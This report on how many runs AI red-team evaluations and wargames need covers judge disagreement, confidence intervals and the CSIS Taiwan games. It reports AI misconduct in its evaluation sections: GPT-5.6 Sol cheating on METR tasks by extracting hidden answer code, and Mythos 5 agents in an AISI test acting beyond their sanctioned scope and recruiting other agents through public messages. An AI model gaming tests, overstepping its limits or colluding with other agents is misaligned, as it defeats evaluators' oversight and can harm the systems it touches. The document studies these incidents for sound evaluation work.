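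The judges disagreed on more than 5% of the replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in "Continuation" to 97% in "Misleading". Two judges tossing fair coins would disagree only half the time, so the 97% probably comes from the judges applying almost opposite ideas of success, not from borderline cases.

Erez and colleagues used a third judge, GPT-5.2, as a reference to find out which of the two was better. Over the 22 disputed categories, Grok agreed with the reference 89% of the time and Garak's built-in judge 72% of the time, though the older built-in judge came closer in four of the categories. A majority vote among three language models matched the reference 88.1% of the time, slightly less than Grok alone.

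These accuracy figures warrant some caution because they are measured against another language model working from similar general instructions. If Garak's rules were written to detect something narrower than "the attack succeeded", they would look inaccurate even when they worked as intended. The check against human judgement was small. The paper's first author labelled 200 replies and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them.

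That check also shows that two judges can disagree about individual replies and still produce similar success rates. GPT-5.2 and the human disagreed on 14 of the 200 replies. GPT-5.2 labelled ten of these as successes and four as failures, while the human did the opposite. Most of these disagreements cancelled out, leaving a net difference of six replies, or 3 percentage points, between the two success rates. The study reports that rates can vary by up to ±33% depending on the judge. Erez and colleagues calculated this range by taking the share of replies on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed and applying it in both directions, so it is a worst case in which every disagreement points the same way. In the categories where Garak's rules and Grok differ on most replies, however, the rates are unlikely to match, because the disagreements would have to split almost evenly between the two directions.

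### When the system breaks the rules of the test

A scoring rule may also have to cover behaviour that the designers didn't want. METR (2026), which tests what AI models can do, faced this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

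Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR had to decide what such an attempt was worth, and the same data gave three very different estimates:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
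|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, and 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The confidence intervals don't capture the choice of scoring rule. Someone who saw only the range of 5 to 40 hours would not know that another defensible rule gives 71 hours.

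None of the three rules is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure can underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly but found a shortcut. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't treat any of the figures as a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. All three estimates also depend on METR's ability to detect cheating, and METR thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat. In a study of how agents behave when they find a loophole, the cheating itself would be the result, and the time horizon would hardly matter.

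### Analysts who watch the same game

Wargame results can also depend on how analysts judge the game afterward. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's handbook, two groups of analysts who watch the same game can reach different results. For example, if a team orders a naval blockade on its third turn and lifts it on its fifth, analysts who ask whether the team ever escalated will record an escalation, while those who ask how the crisis stood at the end may not. The first question works like an at-least-once rule, so a longer game gives a team more chances to be recorded as escalating.

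An umpire's rulings during play are harder to check afterwards than the analysts' choices, because a ruling changes what the players do next and the analysis does not. If the organisers kept full records, a second group of analysts can work through them without seeing the first group's conclusions, at a fraction of the cost of another game. Any difference between the two groups' conclusions then comes from the analysis, since both groups studied the same players and moves.

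## How many repetitions are needed?

The number of runs an exercise needs depends on what its organisers want to claim. A few runs can show that something is possible. Estimating how often it happens usually takes dozens, and telling two similar systems apart can take hundreds. The standard formulas assume that all runs are done under the same conditions, that no run influences another and that the judge makes no mistakes. An exercise that breaks these assumptions usually needs more runs than the formulas give.

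### Seeing an outcome at least once

If an outcome has probability *p* in each run, the chance that it never appears in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Organisers who want a 95% chance of seeing it at least once need enough runs to bring that figure down to 5%:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

For a 95% chance of seeing an outcome at least once, an exercise needs 29 independent runs if the outcome occurs in one run in ten, 59 if it occurs in one in twenty, and 299 if it occurs in one in a hundred. Dividing 3 by *p*, the probability of the outcome in a single run, gives nearly the same answers because ln(0.05) is close to −3.

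If an outcome never occurs in *n* runs, the upper limit of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for its true rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. That limit is 26% for ten runs, 9.5% for thirty and 3% for a hundred. An evaluator who reports "no failures in ten runs" therefore can't rule out a failure rate of one in four.

A red team that only needs to show that an attack is possible can stop at its first success, but it shouldn't calculate a success rate from the number of attempts. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time and many teams each stop at their first success. A team that succeeds on its third try would report a rate of one in three, and a team that succeeds on its first would report 100%. The reported rates would average about 26%.

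### What 122 runs can hide

The AI Security Institute (AISI) found unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. At that rate, a set of ten runs would have a 43% chance of showing none. But the 122 runs cover seven models, and only two of them took unsanctioned actions. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives enough detail to analyze those two separately. The intervals here use Wilson's formula.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | 95% interval for the rate | Chance that ten runs show none |
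|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 11–35% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 0.5–15% | 75% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0–8% | Unknown |
| All seven | 122 | 10 (8%) | 5–14% | 43% |

The pooled rate of 8% describes neither Mythos 5 nor Sol well. A ten-run test would probably have caught the misbehavior in Mythos 5 and missed it in Sol. The other five models averaged only about nine runs each, and nine runs without misbehavior are consistent with a rate as high as 28%, so the test is weak evidence that any of the five would have behaved well.

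Even the intervals for single models are probably too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub inviting other agents on the same challenge to collaborate. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, which later agents found and used. One bad run could therefore make another more likely. AISI traces most of the 19 catalogued actions to a sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent.

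The conditions differed between runs as well. The evaluators were comparing an old version of the simulated network with a new one, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. The 21% for Mythos 5 is an average across these different conditions. The incident shows that Mythos 5 can do such things, but it is of very little use for predicting how often the model would do them elsewhere, and the institute declines to make such a forecast.

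### Estimating how often something happens

For a rate, the number of runs needed depends on how wide a confidence interval is acceptable. Most introductory courses calculate the interval as *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is now the observed rate and *n* is the number of runs. This formula fails badly with few runs. If none of ten runs succeeds, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that success is impossible.

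Wilson's formula avoids this. It keeps every possible true rate for which the observed rate would lie within 1.96 standard errors, and it computes the standard error from the possible true rate instead of the observed one. With *z* = 1.96, the interval is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

After no successes in ten, it runs from 0% to 28%.

Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. The Wilson interval for that success rate is 11–60%, so ten runs are too few to tell whether the attack usually succeeds. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, each run could use up to 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving at that limit. More runs would narrow the interval for that limit but would not predict the success rate at a higher one.

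Organisers can plan the number of runs by assuming a true rate near 50%, where intervals are widest. At that rate, the margin is about 26 percentage points either way with 10 runs, 17 with 30, 10 with 100 and 6 with 300. Quadrupling the number of runs roughly halves the margin.

### Telling two systems apart

The institute later received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that the new checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

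Six in ten has a Wilson interval of 31–83%, which overlaps heavily with the interval for three in ten. Fisher's exact test is a better way to compare the two checkpoints. Given nine successes in the twenty runs, it calculates how often chance alone would split them between the checkpoints at least as unevenly as 3 and 6. This would happen 37% of the time (p = 0.37), so these runs cannot distinguish the two checkpoints. The newer checkpoint would have needed at least 9 successes to differ from 3 in 10 at the usual 5% level.

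AISI had other grounds for calling the new checkpoint stronger. The checkpoint completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before. One completion is enough to show that the checkpoint can do it, so this evidence doesn't depend on comparing success rates.

Checking only whether confidence intervals overlap can also miss a statistically significant difference. With 100 runs each, 30 and 45 successes give intervals of 22–40% and 36–55%, which overlap slightly, yet Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.04.

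Before running a comparison, organisers can work out its power, which is the chance that it will detect a real difference of a stated size. For 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, each system needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

runs, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two true rates. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², in which 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the power.

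A team needs about 80 runs of each system to tell a 20% success rate from a 40% one, or about 90 if it uses Fisher's test, which is stricter. Telling 20% from 30% takes about 290 runs of each. If the two Mythos checkpoints really had rates of 30% and 60%, about 40 runs each would have had a good chance of showing the difference. Ten runs each would have shown it only about 12% of the time.

When the outcome of a run is a number instead of a success or failure, the formula becomes

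*n* = 2 × 7.85 × (*s*/*d*)²

where *s* is the standard deviation between runs and *d* the difference to detect. To detect a difference of one goal between two systems that scatter as much as the ten invented runs in the first section (a standard deviation of 1.8 goals), a team would need about 53 runs of each. Counting the steps an agent completes can therefore be more efficient than asking only whether it finished, provided the steps measure what the team cares about.

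### Measuring the spread itself

Sometimes the spread between runs is what organisers want to know, for instance because they need to decide how far to trust a single run next time. Standard deviations are surprisingly hard to estimate. If outcomes follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the true standard deviation could lie anywhere between these multiples of the observed one:

| Runs | Lower 95% limit | Upper 95% limit |
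|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 × observed | 6.3 × observed |
| 5 | 0.60 × observed | 2.9 × observed |
| 10 | 0.69 × observed | 1.8 × observed |
| 30 | 0.80 × observed | 1.3 × observed |
| 100 | 0.88 × observed | 1.2 × observed |

The first three invented runs met 4, 7 and 5 of the test's twenty goals, with a standard deviation of 1.5. From those runs alone, a team could conclude only that the true standard deviation lay between 0.8 and 9.6 goals. Using all ten runs narrows the range to between 1.3 and 3.3. Three similar results are therefore almost no evidence that an exercise is consistent.

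The limits also depend heavily on the outcomes being normally distributed. If a crisis game tends to end in either an early settlement or all-out war, its outcomes form two clusters, and a standard deviation summarizes them poorly no matter how many times people play the game.

Some evaluators show the range from the worst run to the best, which tends to grow with the number of runs. For a normal distribution, it averages 2.3 standard deviations with five runs, 3.1 with ten and 3.5 with fifteen. In the graph from the first Mythos test, shaded bands show this range for each model. AISI averaged 15 runs of some older models up to 10 million tokens but 5 runs up to 100 million. Those models' bands would tend to narrow where the number of runs drops, even if the agents became no more consistent.

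### More repeats or more scenarios?

A team that can do 250 runs might try 50 attack goals five times each or 250 goals once each. The second option is usually better for learning how the system handles goals of that kind in general.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, set out the reasoning for tests of computer code, and it applies just as well to scenarios. Each scenario has its own chance of success. The variance of these chances from one scenario to another is the between-scenario variance. Within a scenario with chance *p*, a run scores 1 or 0, and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The average of this over all scenarios is the within-scenario variance. Running each scenario *R* times and averaging divides the within-scenario part by *R* but leaves the between-scenario part alone, because repeating a hard scenario doesn't make it easier. Averaging over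 *N* scenarios then divides everything by *N*:

variance of the overall average = (between + within/*R*) ÷ *N*

Suppose the between-scenario variance is 0.06 and the within-scenario variance is 0.12, invented values that fit a system that fails about a quarter of the time. Running 50 scenarios five times each gives a standard error of √((0.06 + 0.12 ÷ 5) ÷ 50) = 0.041. Running 250 scenarios once each gives a standard error of 0.027. Both designs take 250 runs, but the second reduces the 95% margin of error from about 8 percentage points to about 5.

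Two terms describe the loss. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between scenarios, here 0.06 ÷ 0.18, or 0.33. It is zero if all scenarios are equally hard and one if every scenario always gives the same result. The design effect is the factor by which grouping the runs inflates the variance, compared with the same number of independent observations. It equals

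1 + (*R* − 1) × intraclass correlation

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Standard error | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 0.080 | 9.0 | 28 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.041 | 2.3 | 107 |
| 125 | 2 | 0.031 | 1.3 | 188 |
| 250 | 1 | 0.027 | 1.0 | 250 |

There is also a limit to how much repetition can reduce the standard error. With 50 scenarios, going from one run of each to five cuts it from 0.060 to 0.041, but even infinitely many runs would cut it only to 0.035. The remaining error comes from testing only 50 scenarios, and repeating them doesn't show how others would turn out.

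Zhou and colleagues measured the limit on how much repetition can help, using 16 language models and 99 recent programming problems, with five runs for each problem and prompt. An automatic judge tested every program, leaving little doubt about which answers were right. On average, about 80% of the problems either passed all five times or failed all five times. The typical intraclass correlation was 0.74, and even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%. Singh and Vempati's particle-physics tests showed a similar pattern, with most results the same in all five repeats.

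The study also shows that if analysts ignore the grouping and treat all 495 runs of GPT-4.1 under one prompt as independent, they get an interval 8.6 percentage points wide. The correct interval is 18.2 points wide for new problems of the same kind and only 4.1 points wide for the same 99 problems. With intervals that allow for new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

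Red teams should not apply these percentages to their own exercises. The researchers used a temperature of 0.3 for every model that let them set it, and repeats would probably be more useful at a higher temperature or in a test with more scenarios of medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs of each problem, then using the rest of the budget for new problems. The pilot slightly reduces precision, but it is worthwhile because a single run of each problem cannot separate the two sources of variance.

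New scenarios also cost money. If writing one costs *C* times as much as running one, the most efficient number of repeats is

√(*C* × within ÷ between)

With the invented variances and a scenario that costs as much as 50 runs, this gives ten repeats, or about four with the typical variances from the programming study. It therefore makes sense to run an expensive simulated network many times, but the result still describes only that network. AISI has only two such networks and excludes them from its estimates of how long a cyber task AI systems can complete. It bases those estimates on a larger set of shorter tasks and calculates the uncertainty by resampling both tasks and runs. Only six of the tasks take a human eight hours or more, which AISI lists as a source of uncertainty.

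Experiments with people have the same limit. The University of Geneva (2026) warns that more repeats per participant generally cannot make up for too few participants. Repeats help least when each person's answers are consistent. Wargame players are also grouped by team, so twenty players in four teams can provide much less information than twenty separate players.

### Stopping rules from simulation

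People who run computer simulations have long had to decide how many times to run them, often with models that can run thousands of times overnight. Ritter, Schoelles and colleagues (2011), in *Determining the Number of Simulation Runs*, argue that a simulation is a theory and that researchers should run it until they know what it predicts. One run is enough if the simulation contains no randomness. If it is random and runs take little computing time, they consider 10,000 to 100,000 runs a perfectly good answer. The choice is difficult when people take part, the software runs only in real time, or researchers want to try thousands of settings.

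One rule is to continue until the confidence interval is narrow enough. The team makes a few trial runs, calculates their standard deviation *s*, and estimates how many runs it needs for a margin of *h*:

*n* = (*t* × *s*/*h*)²

Here *t* is about 2 for a 95% interval. TxDOT's *13.7.2 Number of Simulation Runs*, part of the Texas transport department's guidance on traffic models, prescribes a similar calculation using the mean and standard deviation of earlier runs. For the red team in the invented example, a margin of half a goal would take about 54 runs. But the trial standard deviation is uncertain. Its limits from ten runs, 1.3 and 3.3 goals, give totals of about 27 and 170 runs, so the team should recalculate as results come in. It should also set a minimum number of runs, because a few results that happen to agree can make the interval look narrow too early.

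Another rule uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Lorscheid and colleagues proposed in 2012 that modellers calculate it for larger and larger sets of runs and stop once it changes by only a small amount. In the invented example it was 0.23 after four runs, 0.34 after six and 0.30 after ten, so it had not settled. A team can use the rule to judge whether its estimate of the scatter is stable, which is useful for describing a simulation, but not whether the average is precise enough for a decision. The rule is also a poor choice for rare failures, because when the mean is close to zero, small changes in it cause large changes in the ratio.

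Power analysis calculates the number of runs needed to detect the smallest difference that would matter, as in the comparison of 20% with 40%. Seri and Secchi recommend it for simulations in their chapter *How Many Times Should One Run a Computational Simulation?*. According to the University of Southern Denmark's notice of a talk by Secchi, *University of Insubria, Varese* (2016), most studies that use agent-based models (simulations of many interacting individuals) run each configuration too few times.

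Repeating runs until the difference is significant is a poor stopping rule. A team that tests its results at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, will find a difference between two identical systems about 14% of the time. Stopping when the confidence interval reaches a chosen width is much safer, because the decision doesn't depend on which system is ahead.

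Simulation researchers can also save runs when comparing two versions of a model by giving both the same random numbers. If the same cars arrive at the same moments in both versions of a traffic model, a busy morning affects both and largely cancels out of the difference. When the paired results have a correlation of 0.8, the comparison needs only a fifth as many runs. In a wargame with dice, organisers could fix the roll for each clash in advance, though this stops helping once the players' choices lead to different clashes. Sharing random numbers rarely works with language models, because the same seed does not produce comparable random variation in two different models. The practical substitute is to give both models the same scenarios, which removes the part of the between-scenario variance that they share.

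When runs are easy to repeat, a team can detect differences too small to matter. With 10,000 runs of each system in the invented example, a difference of 0.06 goals out of twenty would be statistically significant, but no decision could sensibly depend on it. A team with that many runs should report the size of the difference and compare it with the smallest difference it decided in advance to care about.

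### How the rules of thumb hold up

Researchers often choose the number of runs less rigorously than any of these methods would. Ritter and colleagues reviewed 33 papers from a 2004 conference on cognitive modelling, the simulation of human thought. The reported number of runs ranged from 5 to 7,200, and more than a third of the papers didn't report one. The only reasons given for the number chosen were to match the number of human subjects or to provide stable performance. Matching the number of subjects makes little sense, because researchers can recruit only so many people but can easily run the model again.

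Small numbers are common in AI testing too. Erdem's 100 runs per model, which give a margin of about 10 points near 50%, were unusual in a field where 1 to 10 runs is typical. The familiar choices support rather different claims:

| Runs | Highest true rate that no occurrences leave open | Approximate margin for a rate near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | ±37 points |
| 5 | 45% | ±33 points |
| 10 | 26% | ±26 points |
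| 30 | 9.5% | ±17 points |
| 100 | 3% | ±10 points |
| 300 | 1% | ±6 points |

Three runs are enough to catch a broken test or an outcome that happens nearly every time, but they are too few to compare success rates. Even if one system succeeds in all three runs and the other fails all three, a two-sided Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.10.

Three runs can still be adequate when outcomes barely vary. PTV Group, which makes traffic-simulation software, says that three to five runs should be enough for an hour of light traffic on a 10-kilometre stretch of motorway, because travel times there are very stable. It advises more for a city network with complex junctions, especially near capacity, where two trams arriving together can disrupt the signals. The number of runs should depend on how much outcomes vary, as this advice suggests. An AI agent choosing its own route through a computer network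 is more like the city case, and a team that has never measured the variability cannot assume it is small.

The usual classroom answer is thirty, because averages of about thirty independent results often follow a bell curve closely enough for the standard formulas to work. But the resulting confidence interval may still be too wide to be useful. Thirty runs give a fair idea of the spread and will probably reveal anything that happens in one run in ten, but they can't distinguish a 20% success rate from a 30% one.

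### Outcomes too rare to wait for

Repeating runs until an outcome appears is impractical when the outcome is very rare. For a 95% chance of seeing an outcome at least once, a team needs about 300,000 runs if its probability is one in 100,000, and about 3 billion if it is one in a billion. A company whose model answers a billion requests could still encounter an outcome that rare.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares ways to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each is the probability that a particular token will be the model's top-scoring next token when the input is drawn at random from a specified distribution. The model doesn't sample, so only the input is random.

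Importance sampling searches for inputs that trigger the token, then corrects for sampling them more often than they naturally occur. If the search makes a triggering input 10,000 times as common, each hit counts as one ten-thousandth of a hit. The correction is sound in theory, but for the rarest tokens the search often finds no triggering inputs, so the estimate is zero.

A second approach works on the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its scores. An earlier method by Wu and Hilton splits each recorded activation into a part that raises the target token's score and a remainder, then combines every part with every remainder, so a thousand recordings yield a million artificial ones. However, the parts and remainders aren't independent, and the method tends to overestimate the rarest events.

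Parulekar and Liu's own method, a form of multilevel splitting, breaks the rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many activations and keeps those above a threshold for how close they come to producing the token. It copies these and varies the copies at random, without letting them fall below the threshold, then raises the threshold and repeats. If a tenth of the activations pass each stage, nine stages reach a probability of one in a billion, because the probabilities multiply. The estimate depends on a statistical model of which activations are normal, so errors in that model carry over into it.

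Researchers have so far tested the methods only on small models, with one, two or four layers. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, splitting beat the best earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu therefore suggest choosing a method based on which error would be worse, and a safety team may reasonably prefer false alarms to underestimates.

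None of these methods yet provides a failure rate for a large AI agent. They estimate the probability of a single token, while an agent that invents false identities to get malicious code accepted makes hundreds of decisions. They also require access to the model's internals. Their estimates apply to inputs from the chosen distribution, but an attacker deliberately picks unusual inputs.

A red team with a simulator that can save its state could still borrow the idea of splitting. Suppose that one run in ten reaches a company's database server, and that one in twenty runs restarted from that point steals the data. The estimated chance of the whole attack is then one in 200. The team would need about 600 full runs for a 95% chance of seeing such an attack even once, while a hundred runs of each stage would give a rough estimate of its probability. The team would have to restart from many different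 saved runs, because an agent that attracted attention on its way to the server may be less likely to steal the data than one that got there unnoticed.

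## How much do wargames and tabletop exercises vary from one play to the next?

Between plays of a wargame, players learn and make different choices, and the dice rolls differ. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has published enough detail about one game to show how much these factors matter.

*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes 24 plays of a wargame about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. One team commanded China's forces, and the other commanded those of the United States and its partners. Each turn covered three and a half days of fighting, and most plays lasted about six turns, or three weeks of war. The designers kept the game short enough to play in a day.

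### Dice, umpires and players

The designers based most of the rules on past wars and weapons data, and used dice to represent luck in combat. When a salvo of about 25 supersonic missiles approaches a group of ships, an umpire rolls a 20-sided die. A roll of 1 to 6 means no hits, 7 to 13 means one, 14 to 17 means two, and 18 or 19 means three. A 20 destroys the whole group, which allows for disasters such as a crew reacting too late.

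In a worked example, Chinese bombers fire four such salvos at three American ships. The umpire rolls 13, 3, 15 and 2, so three missiles get through, and each puts a ship out of action. Anyone can calculate the odds from the faces of the die. Four salvos have about a 13% chance of scoring two hits or fewer and a 19% chance of destroying the group. Over a whole play with many rolls, much of this luck averages out.

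Umpires in the CSIS game followed 70 pages of rules, but they still had to use their judgement when players tried something plausible that the rules didn't cover. The staff also decided how to score each play at the end, and if the result was unclear when the outside players had finished, they sometimes played a few more turns. Judgement matters much more in a seminar game, where a panel of umpires may decide the result of every move. The same players' game could therefore develop differently under another panel.

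Players' choices caused some of the largest differences between plays. In one play, the Chinese side tried to defend its coastline and invade Taiwan at the same time, and lost its invasion fleet in a single turn. Other Chinese strategies did much better. Cancian and colleagues point out that if the failed invasion had been the only play, it would have led to "a highly erroneous conclusion".

Learning is harder to see in the results. A core group of players who helped to design the game knew the weapons and could play quickly, but such groups tend to settle on a few favourite strategies. Outside players brought new ideas, most of them bad but a few better than anything the core group had tried. The organisers gave each team an "operations officer" from the staff to help these newcomers with the rules, and the officers may also have carried lessons from earlier plays into later ones.

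The organisers learned too, and changed the starting forces after several players with experience in the Pacific told them that the US Navy always keeps submarines in the Philippine Sea. Cancian and colleagues say in their summary that the same rules applied from the first play to the last, but they acknowledge slight changes in their methods chapter. These changes probably made the game more realistic but made early and late plays less comparable.

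### When three extra units lose the battle

Even without players or randomness, a combat model's results can vary erratically with tiny changes in its starting numbers, especially if the model contains rules for making decisions.

In an invented battle, Red starts with a strength of 120, and each turn each side loses strength equal to a tenth of its opponent's. Blue calls for 30 reserves as soon as it falls below 90, and they arrive after the next turn's fighting. Either side retreats if it falls below 75.

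| Blue's starting strength | After turn 1 | After turn 2 | After turn 3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88, calls reserves | 77, rising to 107 with reserves | 97 | Blue, after turn 5 |
| 103 | 91 | 80, calls reserves | 70, retreats | Red |
| 110 | 98 | 87, calls reserves | 77, rising to 107 with reserves | Blue, after turn 5 |

Blue wins with 100 units, loses with 103 and wins again with 110. The three extra units keep Blue just above 90 for one more turn, so it calls for help too late. Any model with thresholds can behave like this, and large models have many. Cancian and colleagues mention a typical threshold rule, which sends spare aircraft to support ground troops once a side has twice as many aircraft as its enemy in the air battle.

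A human commander would probably see the danger and call the reserves early. Cancian and colleagues give this as one reason for using players. In their example, a model keeps sending aircraft that have run out of long-range missiles against well-defended ships until no aircraft are left, while a player would find them another target.

Nobody knows the real starting numbers to within three per cent, so analysts should run even a model without randomness several times, changing the numbers slightly each time. If the winner keeps changing, the model can't support a confident prediction of who would win.

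### What three plays of one scenario showed

CSIS played its base scenario three times. This scenario uses the value the team considered most likely for each uncertain assumption. In it, Taiwan resists, the United States joins the war at once, and American forces can use their bases in Japan.

Two of the plays ended in a decisive Chinese defeat, in which the troops ashore ran out of supplies within ten days. In the third, Chinese forces landed in the south and captured the port of Tainan. American air strikes kept them from using it, and their position was untenable by the 21st day. The staff scored this play as a stalemate "trending against China". China lost at least 90% of its amphibious fleet in all three plays.

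How consistent the results look depends on how the outcome is defined. The invasion failed in all three plays, which gives a 95% one-sided lower bound of about 37% for the failure rate, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. This bound is below 50%, so three plays are too few to show that the invasion fails more often than it succeeds. Decisive defeats happened in only two of the three plays, which lowers the bound to about 13.5%.

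Both figures assume that the plays were independent and that the players came from one participant pool. They also describe only the game. If the designers had overestimated American missiles, every play would have shared the error.

American aircraft losses varied far more than the outcome of the invasion. Across three plays, they ranged from 168 to 372 and averaged 270, so the remaining play must also have had about 270 losses. (Elsewhere, Cancian and colleagues give the average as 283, which would make it 309.) The standard deviation is about 100 aircraft. With only three plays, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average runs from about 20 to about 520, which is too wide to be of much use in planning how many aircraft to buy.

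The United States lost two aircraft carriers in every base play. This consistency comes partly from the set-up, because the scenario begins with two carriers in exposed positions near Okinawa, where the United States has sent them to deter China. Repeating the scenario could not have revealed this. In the plays that left out this show of force, the carriers started farther away.

### Why 24 plays are not 24 repeats

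Nearly all the other plays were excursions, in which the team changed one or more assumptions of the base scenario. Eighteen were pessimistic, meaning favourable to China. All eighteen assumed that the JASSM-ER, an American cruise missile, could not hit ships at sea, and most added other handicaps, such as a late American entry or a slow Taiwanese response. In the team's most extreme scenario, "Ragnarok", Japan stayed neutral and China neutralised the American bombers.

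| Scenario | Plays | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | 2 decisive Chinese defeats, 1 stalemate trending against China |
| Pessimistic | 18 | 4 decisive Chinese defeats, 7 stalemates trending against China, 4 undecided stalemates, 3 stalemates trending towards China |
| Optimistic | 2 | 2 decisive Chinese defeats |
| Taiwan stands alone | 1 | Chinese victory |
| Ragnarok | 1 | Chinese victory |

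These categories add up to 25 if Ragnarok was a single play, one more than the published total.

About a third of the plays in the table end in a decisive Chinese defeat, but that share depends on how many times the team chose to play each kind of scenario, so it can't be read as the probability of such a defeat. If the team had run eighteen optimistic plays and two pessimistic ones, the same game would probably have produced many more Chinese defeats. Ragnarok is an even clearer case. The team designed it to find out what China would need in order to win, so its result doesn't measure how likely a Chinese victory is.

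The plays also can't isolate the effect of most assumptions. The team identified 25 assumptions that mattered, and two possible values for each would give about 33.5 million combinations, so most excursions changed several at once. The players also changed between plays. Cancian and colleagues describe two plays that nominally differed only in how competent Taiwan's ground forces were. One set of players fired its missiles as fast as it could and the other saved them, for reasons unrelated to Taiwan's army.

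Even a comparison that changes one assumption is weak evidence when there are so few plays. When the team changed only the JASSM-ER's ability to hit ships, one play in three ended in a decisive Chinese defeat, compared with two in three for the base scenario. Chance could easily produce that gap. The case for the missile's importance rests instead on how the plays unfolded. In every base play, the United States used up its stock of about 450 specialised anti-ship missiles within a week, but it has thousands of JASSM-ERs.

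The excursions were most useful as a search for counterexamples. The team made conditions worse for the defenders in eighteen plays, and China never clearly won. That is decent evidence that the base result doesn't depend on one favorable assumption, although even eighteen repeats under identical conditions without a Chinese victory would be consistent with a Chinese win rate of up to 15%.

In the pessimistic plays, American aircraft losses ranged from 90 to 774, which Cancian and colleagues attribute mainly to American strategy. Aggressive teams rushed reinforcements to bases near Taiwan and lost them on the ground, while cautious teams held back. This range of nearly 700 aircraft was much larger than the difference in average losses between the pessimistic and base scenarios, which was about 200. Cancian and colleagues rightly refuse to treat such numbers as statistical projections.

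### When other organisers get another result

Public accounts of the US military's classified games suggest that China does better in them than in the CSIS game. More plays of either game would not settle this disagreement about reproducibility.

Cancian and colleagues can only guess at the reasons, because their comparison relies on public descriptions. Many games cover only the first few days of a war, before substantial American reinforcements arrive. Others look for weaknesses in American plans, so the organisers may make the enemy as strong as they can. Seminar games also depend on the umpires' opinions. These explanations are plausible, but they come from one side of the disagreement.

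Rules can differ greatly even when two games cover the same war. *Assassin's Mace*, a teaching game used at American war colleges, includes a Taiwan invasion scenario. When an American F-35 fighter attacks a Chinese J-20, the player rolls a 12-sided die and destroys the target on a 7 or higher, a 50% chance. Cancian and colleagues preferred a much lower rate, because air forces have historically lost under 1% of their aircraft per sortie in most conflicts and about 2% in the Battle of Britain. Identical players would lose aircraft at very different rates under the two sets of rules. Repeating each game a hundred times could give a precise average for each, but the two averages would still differ.

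### Letting the players decide how far to escalate

The same three investigators later ran 26 games of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan for CSIS's *Lights Out?* and concluded that a blockade would create pressures to escalate that are hard to contain.

In most of these games, the organisers, not the players, set each side's level of escalation. The presentation in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) puts the number of such games at 19. The levels ranged from boarding merchant ships to a wider war with attacks on the Chinese mainland and on American bases in Japan. Players gave new orders each week for 20 weeks of game time, while computer models calculated how many ships got through and how much electricity Taiwan could produce. In one such game, electricity fell to 35% of its peacetime level before convoys restored it, and Taiwan and the United States lost more than a hundred merchant ships.

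Fixing the level of violence makes it easier to compare what each level costs. But it removes the players' decision to escalate, so these 19 games can't show how often a blockade would turn into a larger war. For that, the investigators ran five free-play games in which both sides chose their own level. Some teams went to a high level of violence and others found a way to limit it. (The two groups make 24 games, and the presentation does not account for the other two.)

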